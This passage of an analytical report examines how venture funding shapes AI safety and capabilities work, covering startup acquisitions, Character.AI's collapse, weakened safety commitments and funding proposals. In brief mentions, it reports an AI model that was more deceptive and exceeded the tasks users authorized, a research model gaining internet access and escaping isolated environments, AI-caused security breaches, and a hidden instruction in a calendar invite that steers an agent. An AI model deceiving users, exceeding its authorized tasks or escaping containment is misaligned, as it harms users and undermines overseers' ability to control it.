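| Zenity | F5 | December | About $700 million | $105 million |

Deutscher (2026) gives the price for Entro in *SailPoint acquires AI agent security startup Entro for reported $200M*. Otto (2026), in *CrowdStrike moves to acquire Fiddler and Dreadnode*, cites a Wall Street Journal report for the prices of those two companies. Many other deals had no published price. For instance, Cisco announced in June that it would buy WideField Security, having recently bought Astrix Security and Galileo, which tests AI applications (Kovar, 2026, *Cisco Bets On WideField Security Acquisition To Tackle Agentic AI Security Gap*).

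#### The purchases as a reward

The five purchases total $2.4 billion, about 1.8 times what the security and reliability startups in the first table raised in fifteen months. They also happened quickly. Dreadnode raised $14 million in early 2025 and had a buyer less than two years later, whereas the companies that went public in 2025 had waited a median of almost eight years. Cisco's investment arm invested in WideField in March 2026, and Cisco agreed to buy it in June.

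A fund with a ten-year life has good reason to like acquisitions. The seed figures are consistent with this, since investors backed agent security startups heavily in the third quarter, just after SailPoint, Cisco and Cyera announced their deals. But the investors may simply have been responding to the same customer demand that attracted the buyers.

Small funds do especially well from sales of this size. Ralston's fund invests at valuations of up to $10 million, so its $100,000 buys about 1% of a company. If later rounds halved that stake, a sale at Fiddler's price would still return $2 million, or 20 times the investment.

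The products may also work better if a large company owns them. Anand of F5 argues that Zenity understands what an agent is supposed to do but can block it only where other companies' software allows. F5 can block traffic anywhere on its customers' networks but doesn't know what the agent should be doing. Together they could let an agent read the calendar invite but stop it from following the hidden instruction. Anand was defending a $700 million purchase, but the argument is reasonable.

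#### The purchases as a ceiling

These prices are modest for all but the smallest venture funds. A $100 million fund that owned 15% of each of the five companies in the table would receive $359 million, and would have needed all five to triple its limited partners' money. A 0.6% stake in Cursor would be worth about the same amount at the $60 billion SpaceX agreed to pay for it.

Founders have reason to sell early, since large companies can copy their products. Investors now ask founders what would still belong to the startup if OpenAI or Anthropic launched the same feature tomorrow (Fortune, 2026). A startup that tests models or filters prompts may have no good answer. Palmer (2026), in *Cybersecurity M&A Roundup*, describes security companies bringing AI tools in-house as a defining theme of much of 2026, and each purchase leaves the remaining startups with a larger competitor.

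An acquisition also changes what the product is for. CrowdStrike will turn Fiddler into Falcon Observe, a part of its own platform. George Kurtz, CrowdStrike's chief executive, calls safety "the bigger opportunity", by which he means letting companies run AI at full speed with a human in control. He argues that a company will use more agents if it is certain it can stop them. This may well make customers safer, but an acquirer with that strategy has little reason to pay for research that would lead customers to use fewer agents.

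Independence matters most for companies that test AI models. When OpenAI buys a testing company, it owns a tool that could find faults in its own products, and rivals may hesitate to use that tool on theirs. Insurers and regulators would also have one fewer neutral tester to choose from.

#### Goodfire

Talks between OpenAI and Goodfire complicate both readings. OpenAI explored buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, according to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI 'Thinks'*. OpenAI's staff had spent the summer of 2026 trying to understand how its AI had caused security breaches inside and outside the company. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, spoke with Goodfire several times. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reports that the talks also covered a partnership, and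 that Altman was particularly interested in the work of Nick Cammarata, a former OpenAI researcher who had moved to Goodfire.

Goodfire has so few possible customers that it should have been worth little to a venture fund. But a developer in trouble may pay for what the research can do for the developer's own models, regardless of what the startup earns. At a price of $5 billion, a 15% stake in Goodfire would be worth $750 million, enough on its own to make a $100 million fund a great success. That price would be four times Goodfire's valuation in February, and the breaches may explain part of the difference.

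If investors expect more offers like this, they will have a reason to fund interpretability startups that they would otherwise reject for lack of customers. But one set of talks is weak evidence, and OpenAI had not announced a purchase by early December. Anthropic is one of Goodfire's investors, and a sale to OpenAI would give one developer control of a company that several could work with.

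## Does venture funding change what AI companies build?

Venture funding can affect what AI companies build by influencing which companies exist, how much computing power they can buy, how fast they have to grow, and what terms they must accept. The effects on new companies and on computing are easy to document. It is much harder to show that investors made a company less careful, because competition for customers can have the same effect.

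### Which companies get started

Noam Shazeer and Daniel de Freitas built a chatbot at Google, which reportedly declined to release it over safety and fairness concerns. They left in 2021 and founded Character.AI, whose users talk to invented or historical characters. In 2023, the venture firm a16z led a $150 million round that valued the company at $1 billion, according to *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (Koebler, 2026).

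Venture funding let the two researchers who founded Character.AI get around their cautious employer, Google. But they needed only one lead investor, so the case doesn't show that herding matters. The funding may also have mattered less than it seems, because OpenAI released ChatGPT within three months of Character.AI's public opening and Google released its own chatbot soon afterwards.

Anthropic's founders also left a larger company, and raised their early money from unusual investors. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who had long worried about the dangers of AI, led the first large round in 2021. Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX later collapsed, led the second in 2022. These investors probably weren't following a venture capital trend, since the rush into AI had barely begun. Their money still added a competitor in building more capable models, so investors who care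 about safety can also speed up deployment.

Investors' enthusiasm might also change what founders choose to build. Startups that make coding agents, such as Cognition, have raised billions of dollars, but two of the best-known companies that switched to coding did so before the largest rounds. Exafunction had raised about $28 million to help companies use chips more efficiently when it turned to a coding assistant in 2022. Its founders thought their original service would become a commodity. The founders of Anysphere, which makes Cursor, first worked on AI for mechanical engineers, partly because coding already looked crowded. They switched because coding interested them more.

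It is harder to tell why founders switched to coding agents after Cognition's large rounds. They may have been following investors, or they may have noticed that customers were buying these products. A better test would be whether founders switch after a rival announces a round but before outsiders know its product is selling.

### How much computing companies can buy

The link between money and capabilities is clearest in the largest rounds, because training and running models takes so much computing. In March 2025, OpenAI agreed to a $40 billion round led by SoftBank. About $18 billion of it was reportedly for Stargate, a $500 billion plan to build data centers, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Secures $40B in Historic Funding Round*. Stargate aims to have 10 gigawatts of computing capacity in the United States by 2029, according to SiliconANGLE's *SoftBank reportedly finalizes OpenAI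 investment with $22.5B cash infusion* (2025). The $18 billion would pay for less than 4% of the plan, so the rest has to come from lenders, partners and later investors.

AI companies can't turn extra money into computing capacity immediately. OpenAI raised $122 billion in the first quarter of 2026, but in September it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan because it was short of capacity (Siddiqui, 2026, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*). When capacity is short, chips that run a safety experiment can't serve customers or train the next model. A better-funded developer can more easily do all three, but its managers may still give safety a small share of the computing.

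Computing can also use up a smaller company's funding quickly. Character.AI spent $13.8 million a month on computing in 2024, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), which takes its figures from 404 Media's report on the bankruptcy filings. At that rate, the $150 million round would have lasted less than eleven months. The company's total revenue never exceeded $5.3 million a month.

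### Growing fast enough for the next round

The need to raise another round can make it expensive to stop and fix a safety problem. Suppose a startup has annual sales of $10 million and needs to reach $22 million in 18 months to justify the typical price rise for an AI company. If sales stay flat for three months while it fixes a safety problem, then grow at the same rate as before, they will reach only $19.3 million. Investors can see the missing $2.7 million but not the accidents that the delay prevented. The shortfall might only lower the price of the next round, but it could put a company nearly out of cash out of business.

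Character.AI is the most troubling case of a company that needed to grow. In September 2024, its leaders worried about a sharp slowdown in user growth, which the interim chief executive told staff was partly due to children and students returning to school. The Information's *Before Google's $2.7 Billion Deal With AI Startup, a Stark Warning on Safety* reported that employees also worried about how the chatbots affected children. In October, the mother of a 14-year-old Florida boy sued the company, alleging that he had died by suicide after forming a bond with one of its chatbots, and other families later sued too.

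In a separate complaint, the Kentucky Attorney General alleged that Character.AI had no effective age checks, no parental controls and inadequate filters for violent or sexual content. The company announced in October 2025 that it would stop open-ended chats for users under 18, and Fortune (2026) reported that it agreed in January 2026 to settle lawsuits over minors. Lawsuits and regulators seem to have changed the product more than investors did.

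On October 12, 2026, the company filed for bankruptcy. Its chief executive blamed legal, regulatory and operational problems, according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*. Koebler reports that the company considered its business unsustainable even without the legal costs. It was still losing $8 million to $9 million a month in August, after introducing advertising, cutting staff and moving to cheaper chips. In early December, the company announced that a buyer had bid just over $32 million for its platform at auction, about 3% of its 2023 valuation.

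This sequence does not prove that investors caused the harm. The founders wanted to build a chatbot before they had any investors, and keeping users talking is a sensible goal for any company that sells subscriptions. Google also paid $2.7 billion in August 2024 to license Character.AI's technology and hire its founders. Much of that money reportedly bought out the company's investors at about two and a half times the 2023 valuation, so by September the pressure to grow probably came more from computing bills than from investors hoping for another round.

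Companies without venture investors have made similar choices. In 2025, Meta, a public company that Mark Zuckerberg controls, confirmed that its internal guidelines had allowed its chatbots to have romantic conversations with children, and said it had removed those passages. Families have sued OpenAI over suicides by ChatGPT users, including a 16-year-old boy, although OpenAI denies responsibility for his death.

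The case against Character.AI's investors would be much stronger if board minutes showed that they had opposed age checks. The sale to Google does show that investors can profit from a product before its worst consequences affect the company, as SoftBank's Vision Fund did with Cruise's robotaxis.

### Conditions attached to the money

Investors can write conditions into a funding agreement, as SoftBank did with OpenAI. OpenAI started as a nonprofit and later added a business arm that limited investors' profits. SoftBank could cut the $40 billion round to $20 billion if OpenAI failed to become a for-profit company by the end of 2025, according to Reuters' *OpenAI must complete for-profit transition by year-end to raise full $40 billion* (2025). TechRepublic reported a possible cut of $10 billion. An earlier agreement with investors had given OpenAI two years to make the change.

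SoftBank also agreed to pay in stages, with $7.5 billion at first and another $22.5 billion by the end of the year, while other investors contributed $10 billion (Fortune, 2025). Investors would receive notes that turned into ordinary shares only after the restructuring, according to a CNBC story carried by NBC Philadelphia. These terms gave OpenAI a strong reason to restructure quickly, but it had announced its plan before the SoftBank deal, so they probably affected the timing of the restructuring more than the decision to do it.

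The attorneys general of California and Delaware also influenced the result by objecting to OpenAI's original plan, which would have ended the nonprofit's control. When OpenAI completed the restructuring in October 2025, its nonprofit foundation still controlled the company. Microsoft received a 27% stake worth about $135 billion, and OpenAI became freer to raise capital, according to Fortune (2025). SoftBank paid the rest of its investment in December.

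None of the reported conditions concerned a particular product or safety practice. They affect what OpenAI builds indirectly, because a company that can sell ordinary shares can raise more money and buy more computing power. SoftBank had also agreed to supply most of the round, so it is not a typical example of an investor following others.

### Safety promises that depend on rivals

The rules that AI developers write for themselves are better evidence of pressure. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) explains how the company tracks dangerous capabilities, such as helping people make biological or chemical weapons, and what safeguards those capabilities require. In the April 2025 update, OpenAI said it "may adjust" its requirements if another leading developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

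OpenAI attached four conditions to this adjustment. It would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than its rival's. The clause drew criticism, and Max Tegmark, president of the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, was among those who commented, according to Fortune (2025).

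Suppose OpenAI's safeguards block 99% of requests for help with a weapon, and a rival releases an equally capable model that blocks only 50%. A determined attacker would use the rival's model, so OpenAI could argue that lowering its block rate to 95% would add little danger. That argument is reasonable for one company, but a third developer could use it too, and companies would end up judging themselves against the least careful one.

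Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, adopted in 2023, committed it to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Anthropic dropped this commitment in the version it released on February 24, 2026. One executive told TIME that it didn't make sense to make commitments alone if "competitors are blazing ahead", Semafor reported. The company also blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost.

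Anthropic (2026) presented the new version of its policy as a way to keep what had worked and make its decisions more transparent. The company now publishes risk reports and a plan for future safety work, and allows outside review. The version in force since July, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), includes an appendix called "Commitments Related to Competitors". So Anthropic kept its policy but gave up the part that would have been most expensive to maintain.

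Both companies cited their rivals, and neither mentioned investors. A company would probably not admit to giving in to its investors, but competition is a plausible explanation. Anthropic raised $30.6 billion in the same quarter it changed its policy, so it wasn't short of money. Some of those investors may have disliked owning shares in a company that had promised to stop under certain conditions, though there is no public evidence that any objected. Venture money contributes to the competitive pressure indirectly, by helping to fund the rivals.

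### Slowing down while money was plentiful

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and its coding agent, Codex, in October 2026. In late September, the company confirmed that it would not release the model because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026). *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (The News International, 2026) attributes the decision to concerns that researchers raised during internal testing. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks that users had authorized.

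OpenAI also paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited internet access. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes the pause and the stricter rules that followed. The company had already paused some training in August, according to ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026). US AI companies raised about $71 billion in the third quarter, so a halt in AI investment did not cause OpenAI's slowdown.

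These decisions are evidence that a heavily funded company can put safety ahead of a release date. But they don't show that OpenAI resisted its investors, who may have wanted the same delay for purely commercial reasons. An incident in July involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, had shown that isolated computing environments could not reliably contain OpenAI's systems, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*. Customers are unlikely to pay for an agent that deceives them or does things they haven't authorized.

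The delays were also short. The September pause lasted eleven days, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, about a month after the planned date for GPT-6.1. Longer pauses would be a harder test. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, OpenAI says that its pause hurt it competitively and that a developer who holds back alone can lose ground. Siddiqui reports that Sam Altman had discussed pausing jointly with rivals at a staff meeting in September.

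Plentiful money may even have made the pauses easier. A company with years of cash can stop training for a week or two without worrying about payroll, and its investors are less likely to panic. Character.AI, which was losing millions of dollars a month and struggling to keep employees, had much less room for delays. A hot market could therefore also help safety by lowering financing risk.

#### Anthropic's shareholders

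Fortune reported that Anthropic's filing to go public, dated October 26, 2026, would give ordinary shareholders almost no control. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees may not directly hold Anthropic stock, elects a majority of the board. On almost all other matters, a single share held through the seven co-founders' holding company carries 50.1% of the vote. The founders lose this control if fewer than three of them remain in the holding company for 90 days.

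Shareholders who wanted Anthropic to release a model before its safety staff were satisfied therefore could not outvote the founders or replace most of the directors. This is strong protection against one kind of pressure, but investors can still refuse to buy shares, and Anthropic will need a great deal of money as long as it competes to build the most capable models. The founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their equity, so they have both charitable and personal reasons to want a high share price.

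The structure also can't protect Anthropic from competitive pressure. The trust already existed when the company dropped its promise to pause. If competition was the main reason for that decision, giving shareholders even less power would not have prevented it.

### How much does venture capital matter beside other causes?

Large technology companies could pay for most AI computing without venture funds. Microsoft planned to invest $190 billion in 2026, Amazon $200 billion and Google $185 billion, according to Where's Your Ed At, a newsletter critical of the AI industry. That is $575 billion in one year, nearly as much as the $596 billion all US venture funds raised from 2022 to mid-2026. Some of the spending is for warehouses and ordinary cloud computing, but much of it is for AI.

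Customer demand limits investors' influence on what AI companies build. Character.AI had famous founders, a leading venture firm and a large audience, but too few users would pay. Businesses do pay for coding agents, so Microsoft, Google and other established companies would have had a reason to build them even if venture investors had preferred something else. Microsoft's GitHub released its coding assistant, Copilot, to a limited group in 2021, before the current boom.

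Governments put less money into AI companies than private investors do. In July 2025, the US Defense Department awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The full $800 million would be less than half a percent of what US AI startups raised that year. China's government set up a national AI investment fund of about $8 billion in 2025. Governments probably have more influence through other means, such as chip export restrictions, data center permits and the power to block a company's restructuring.

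Researchers' own ambitions often come before the investment. OpenAI was founded in 2015 as a nonprofit to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most things people can, and didn't create its for-profit arm until 2019. Character.AI's founders hoped to "bring personalized superintelligence to everyone on Earth", according to Futurism. After they left, the chief executive, Karandeep Anand, said the company had given up on that goal. Lack of money may therefore stop a company from pursuing an ambitious capability, but investors don't seem to have given these founders their goals.

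American investors have little influence over Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and adapt. A Chinese hedge fund paid for DeepSeek's early models, and the technology company Alibaba pays for its own. American companies use these models too. In November 2026, the Republican chairs of two House committees named Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of Cursor as examples, according to The Record. Character.AI stopped developing its own large models and adapted open-weight ones to save money. A startup can now offer a capable product without a huge funding round, though it still has to pay to run the model and make sure it is safe.

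### What would less herding have changed?

If venture investors copied one another less, general-purpose chatbots and coding agents would probably still exist in much the same form, perhaps some months later. OpenAI, Google and Microsoft had begun the work before most investors arrived, and customers wanted the products. But there would probably be fewer startups selling nearly identical agents, and newer model developers such as xAI and Safe Superintelligence might have raised less. Demand for tools that secure AI agents would also be lower if fewer companies had agents to secure.

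Fewer well-funded rivals might make safety promises easier to keep. Suppose OpenAI has five serious competitors, and each has a 20% chance in a given year of releasing a dangerous model without adequate safeguards. If those chances are independent, there is a 67% chance that at least one of them does. If two of the five existed only because of venture herding, the chance without them would be 49%. The 20% is invented, and the chances aren't fully independent because companies probably copy one another's safety standards. Less herding would reduce the pressure to break safety promises but not remove it, because Google, Meta and the Chinese developers would still be competing.

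The direct gain for safety startups depends on what investors would have done instead. AI companies other than the four largest fundraisers raised $102.3 billion in the first half of 2026. If a fifth of that came from investors who were only following others, those investors supplied about $20 billion. Security and reliability startups received 0.79% of the money in this part of the market in the first quarter. If investors had spread the $20 billion across AI in the same proportions, these startups would have received about $160 million of it. If independent investors had put ten times that share into safety, the startups would have received $1.6 billion, which is more than they raised in all of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026.

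The smaller figure seems more likely. Independent investors would still want customers, early evidence and a chance of enormous success, and most alignment research offers none of these. Many would also have put the money into startups outside AI, such as drug developers or manufacturers. Less herding would probably have done more for those companies than for AI safety.

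## What could move more money toward safety and reliability?

Most proposals for moving money toward AI safety would work even without herding, because they address other causes of the funding shortage, such as a lack of customers. Herding might strengthen the response, since each investor would expect the others to respond too.

| Why safety work is short of money | Proposals | What changes for an investor who watches the others |
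|---|---|---|
| Too few paying customers | Legal duties, public purchasing, liability, insurance | She can expect later investors to see sales |
| Weak or slow evidence | Shared tests, audits, incident reports | She sees results directly and needn't infer them from rivals' choices |
| Benefits that go to people who don't pay | Grants, government programs, advance purchase commitments | The company depends less on later investors |
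| Fund managers' own incentives | Due diligence on harm, demands from limited partners | Disagreeing with rivals costs her less |

### Legal duties and public purchasing

A law requiring companies to test or monitor their AI systems would give makers of testing and monitoring tools customers who have to buy. It would also lower financing risk, the risk that a startup can't raise its next round. Early investors usually have to guess what later investors will want to fund, but with such a law they would know that later investors could see the same demand.

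In 2014, the US Securities and Exchange Commission began to require stockbrokers that hold customers' money and securities to report on their internal controls. Other brokers had no such duty, so Charoenwong, Kowaleski and colleagues, in *RegTech*, could compare the two groups before and after the change. Their data covered 3,317 brokers, according to Texas McCombs' *Regulatory Tech Costs Can Have Benefits, Too*.

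The brokers under the new duty became 16% more likely to start using software that brings a company's records into one system. They also used 19% more servers, and their technology budgets rose by 24%. The chance of a customer complaint or employee misconduct fell by four percentage points, although the rule wasn't about either. Charoenwong and colleagues think this was because better records made it easier to supervise staff.

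The costs fell hardest on small firms. Profits dropped by 14% on average but by 24% at smaller brokers. The smallest brokers saved less than a tenth of their extra technology spending by avoiding complaints. Larger brokers could spread the cost over more business, and the industry became more concentrated. Much of the new spending went on general business software and servers, which established suppliers sell, so a duty to test AI might help startups less than its supporters expect.

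#### What Europe's privacy law did to venture investment

The GDPR, Europe's data protection law, took effect in May 2018, with fines of up to 4% of a company's worldwide revenue. Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman compared venture deals in the EU and elsewhere between January 2014 and April 2019. INFORMS's *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds* (2021) reports that the number of deals for EU startups fell by 26.1% relative to US startups after the law took effect. A comparison with the rest of the world gave a similar result, which suggests that an American boom didn't cause the gap. The fall was about 31% for startups that relied heavily on data and 30.3% for those no more than three years old.

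Privacy and data security startups did much better. In Europe, they received 50% more investments per month after the GDPR's announcement, according to AdExchanger's *Academic Study Shows European Startup Investments Diminished in the Wake of GDPR*. Similar startups in the United States also gained, but by less. The extra deals were far too few to offset the losses elsewhere.

A rising share of funding can be misleading. Suppose 2 of every 100 European venture deals went to privacy and security startups before GDPR, and 3 of 74 did afterward. Their share would have doubled to about 4%, although only one more startup had raised money. A strict AI law could similarly raise the ratio of safety funding to capability funding, mostly by driving away capability funding.

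The GDPR also affected the investors whom others tend to follow. In a later summary, Jia, Jin and Wagman report that deals by foreign investors fell by 22.2% relative to the United States, compared with 12.1% for investors from the startup's own country. Jin, Leccese and colleagues (2025) found in *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* that US investors also led fewer European rounds. Small firms often wait for a famous one to lead, so a startup could have lost several investors when one American firm withdrew. The Americans' retreat eased over time, according to NBER's *Privacy Regulation and Transatlantic Venture Investment*, so uncertainty about what the law required may have caused part of it.

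#### The rules that exist now

Lawmakers can avoid burdening young companies by imposing duties only on large ones. *AI Governance through Markets* (Tomei, Jain and Franklin, 2025) favors fitting the rules to a company's size, and California has done so. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, requires large AI companies to report the risks of their systems and the safeguards they use. But *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) points out that the law limits penalties to $1 million. Anthropic raised $65 billion in the second quarter of 2026. The law may create some work for evaluators, but the threat of such a small fine won't create much.

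The EU's AI Act requires risk management, record-keeping and human oversight for uses it considers high-risk, such as hiring and credit scoring. These duties were due to begin in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 for most uses and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. With that delay, a startup that had raised money to sell compliance software for the 2026 deadline would probably need another funding round before its customers had to comply. Investors who expect lawmakers to move deadlines will count less on demand created by regulation, as clean energy investors did once a price on carbon looked unlikely.

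In the summer of 2026, members of both parties in the US Congress backed legislation that raised the possibility of the government shutting down dangerous AI systems, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows*. The power to shut systems down could matter to investors even if officials seldom used it. Cruise's investors had reason to care about its conduct because California could take away its permits, and an AI developer facing a shutdown would pay well for convincing evidence that its system was safe.

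Governments can also create customers for AI testing without regulating anyone, by attaching conditions to what they buy. Suppose a government spends $5 billion a year on AI systems and requires suppliers to put 2% of each contract into independent tests. Testing companies would then have $100 million a year in sales and, at ten times sales, would be worth $1 billion together, enough to interest ordinary venture funds. The US government gave the semiconductor industry a similar start by buying early chips. But a testing company that relied on one large government customer would be in trouble if the next administration dropped the condition.

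### Liability and insurance

If companies had to pay for the harm their AI systems caused, they would have a reason to buy safety tools without a regulator choosing the tools. Software makers mostly avoid paying because their customers have to accept contracts that disclaim all liability, according to Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*. Courts threw out similar disclaimers for physical products in the twentieth century. The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to help people harmed by AI claim compensation but has since withdrawn it, according to Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*.

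Liability would do less for alignment research than for product safety. A developer that fears lawsuits will pay to make its own products safer, but it gains little from research that its rivals can use for free. A legal scholar writing for the Institute for Law & AI, a research group, wants liability to be the centerpiece of AI policy but concedes that it cannot solve public good problems.

#### How an insurer could create demand

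Suppose a data leak would cost a company $10 million, and its AI agents have a 2% chance of causing one each year. An insurer would have to charge at least $200,000 a year to cover the expected loss. If a monitoring tool halves the risk, the insurer can cut the premium by $100,000 a year, and the company will save money if the tool costs less than that.

The insurer may also be the first to learn whether the tool works. One customer can't tell a 2% risk from a 1% risk, but an insurer with about 4,600 similar clients, half of them using the tool, would have a good chance of seeing the difference in one year's claims. An investor who couldn't judge the tool herself could then look at the insurer's discount. She would be following someone else's opinion, but the insurer loses money if that opinion is wrong.

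Cyber insurance offers some encouragement. Insurers in the 2010s struggled to assess the risk of cyberattacks, and Tech Policy Press credits their caution with helping to make multi-factor authentication standard. (This is the practice of asking for a second proof of identity, such as a code sent to a phone.)

So far, though, many insurers have avoided covering AI. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), citing The Information, reports that US state regulators approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage from corporate policies. Erin Kenneally, whose company sells insurers evidence for pricing AI risk, says in Hinton's *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover* (2026) that insurers are excluding AI faster than they are adding cover for it, and that many businesses have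 lost protection without knowing it.

Insurance exclusions can also create demand for safety, if companies know about them, because an uninsured company bears the whole loss. Harbor, a San Francisco startup, raised $10 million in October 2026 to serve such companies, according to Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026). It plans to monitor every agent a customer runs, block harmful actions and insure the remaining risk. A company that sells both the monitoring and the insurance has to pay when its monitoring fails, which gives customers a better guarantee than a certificate does.

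#### When insurance makes things worse

An insured company has less reason to be careful, a problem economists call moral hazard. Trout (2025) argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that insurance reduces harm only if measures such as inspections, deductibles and refusals to cover careless clients more than make up for this. He expects the least benefit for small risks and faulty products, because market forces already give companies some reason to be careful.

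Insurance has the most potential for rare catastrophes that hurt outsiders. A developer with $1 billion in assets that could cause $100 billion of harm has a financial reason to worry about only the first billion, since it can't pay the rest. Insurers usually exclude such catastrophes, so Trout proposes a law that would make a few leading developers insure against them, ideally through a single specialized insurer that they own together. He would bar each developer from setting up its own insurer. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an insurance startup that could gain from more AI insurance, although it didn't fund the research.

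Skeptics can point to insurers that charged too little in order to win market share, or that helped clients meet formal requirements and avoid blame. The Institute for Law & AI's *Liability and Insurance Comments* (2025) warns that insurance probably won't work without liability, because a company that never has to pay for harm has nothing to insure. This applies mainly to harm to others. A business whose agent deletes its own files already bears the loss, and AI security companies already serve roughly this group of customers.

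### Tests and reports that everyone can see

Making more information public is the proposal most directly aimed at herding, because a little news can end a cascade. In the earlier example, investors needed to be 70% sure that the safety tool worked, but even a good trial result left them only 60% sure. If the tool also passes a public test that is right 80% of the time, they will be 86% sure after a good trial and 73% sure after a bad one. The safety tool then has as good a chance of a second round as the coding agent had.

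Investors have little reason to pay for such a test, since their rivals could read the result for free. A government institute or a charity could pay, or the law could require developers to pay. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has called for independent evaluators inside the companies that build the most advanced models, according to the Federation of American Scientists. This would create steady work for evaluators, but their findings would help investors only if somebody published them.

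The usual objection to audits is that companies may learn to pass a test without becoming safer. On the R-Judge benchmark, a program that called everything unsafe would have outscored several real models, which shows how easily this could happen. A shared test can also make herding worse, because if every investor relies on the same flawed score, they will all back the same bad product, much as entrepreneurs in a boom are misled by the same glowing reports. A writer for the Institute for Law & AI also worries that checks by outside firms could become a formality as the AI insurance market grows.

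Using several independent tests would help, especially if the testers kept some questions secret and changed them regularly. Insurers could check the tests against real losses. A test that didn't predict claims would soon be of no use to them, even if investors thought highly of it.

Incident reports provide a different kind of evidence because they describe events that nobody staged to make a product look good. Hinton reports that ordinary cybersecurity controls did not help in 92% of AI incidents. If that figure is accurate, investors can infer that existing security products leave a gap. But the death in Tempe hardly changed investment in self-driving cars, so a single report may not be enough. Regularly published figures that let investors compare companies, as Waymo's crash statistics do, would probably work better.

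Voluntary disclosure is easier to arrange but less dependable. Several leading developers have adopted common safety measures, but there is little evidence that they work in the long run, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Anthropic's decision to drop its promise to pause is one reason to doubt them.

### Paying for work that has no customers

Legal duties and better tests would bring little money to research that nobody can sell. Such research needs direct funding, which charities now provide for most alignment research done outside the AI developers.

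Governments have begun to help. Britain's £15 million Alignment Project offered outside researchers grants, computing power and, for work that might become a business, a route to venture investment. In April 2025, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder, invited up to five teams to compete for a single £18 million grant to run, as a nonprofit, a large part of the research in its Safeguarded AI program (ARIA, 2025). In the United States, the Federation of American Scientists' *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership* makes a national security case for speeding up research into how models work.

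ARIA's plan resembles venture capital in that it spent a little on information before committing a lot. But the winner wouldn't have to please new investors a year later, so it would face much less financing risk. The drawback is that one panel's mistake could waste most of the money.

#### Safety companies that drift

Grants and small investments can also start companies. Catalyze Impact ran a program in London over the winter of 2024 to 2025 for eleven new AI safety organizations. At least three were for-profit, and most of the others were nonprofits or expected to be. Many wanted between $100,000 and $700,000, so the average grant from Coefficient Giving would have covered any of those amounts.

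Some people who worry about AI oppose funding safety companies because such companies may turn to capability work when investors ask for growth. They most often cite Anthropic. Much smaller organizations can face the same choice. One that uses AI agents to automate safety research, as two in the Catalyze program hoped to, could sell almost the same system to companies that want to automate other research.

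Supporters of for-profit safety work reply that a few famous cases don't establish a pattern. They add that grant-funded researchers can spend years on the wrong problem, while a company learns quickly if nobody wants its product. The second argument is convincing for monitoring tools but weak when a product mainly benefits people who aren't buying it. Founders can reduce the risk by taking investment late, as Apart advises, or by writing the purpose into the company's legal form, but neither protects a company that can't pay its bills without the capability work.

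#### Promising to buy what doesn't exist yet

A funder can also promise to buy a product if someone makes it, which economists call an advance market commitment. The best-known example began in 2007, when five countries and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion for a vaccine against pneumococcus, a bacterium that killed more than 700,000 young children a year in developing countries. Kremer, Levin and Snyder, who all helped design the program, explain how it worked in *Advance Market Commitments* (2020).

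Manufacturers competed for ten-year contracts at no more than $3.50 a dose. Developing countries needed about 200 million doses a year, and a company that promised a given share of them received the same share of the program's $1.5 billion fund, paid as an extra sum on its early sales. Pfizer and GSK each began by promising 30 million doses, or 15% of the total, which entitled each of them to $225 million. The program tied the money to promised capacity because, with only a subsidy on each dose, a company with no rivals could have built a small factory and collected the whole fund slowly.

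More than 150 million children had received the pneumococcal vaccine by 2020, saving an estimated 700,000 lives. Kremer and colleagues compared these results with those for a rotavirus vaccine, which the same buyer supplied without an advance commitment. Coverage in poor countries caught up with the world average almost five years faster for the pneumococcal vaccine. They calculate that 67 million fewer infants would have received it at the rotavirus vaccine's pace. This is weak evidence for the commitment's effect, because it relies on a single comparison vaccine and nobody knows what would have happened without the commitment.

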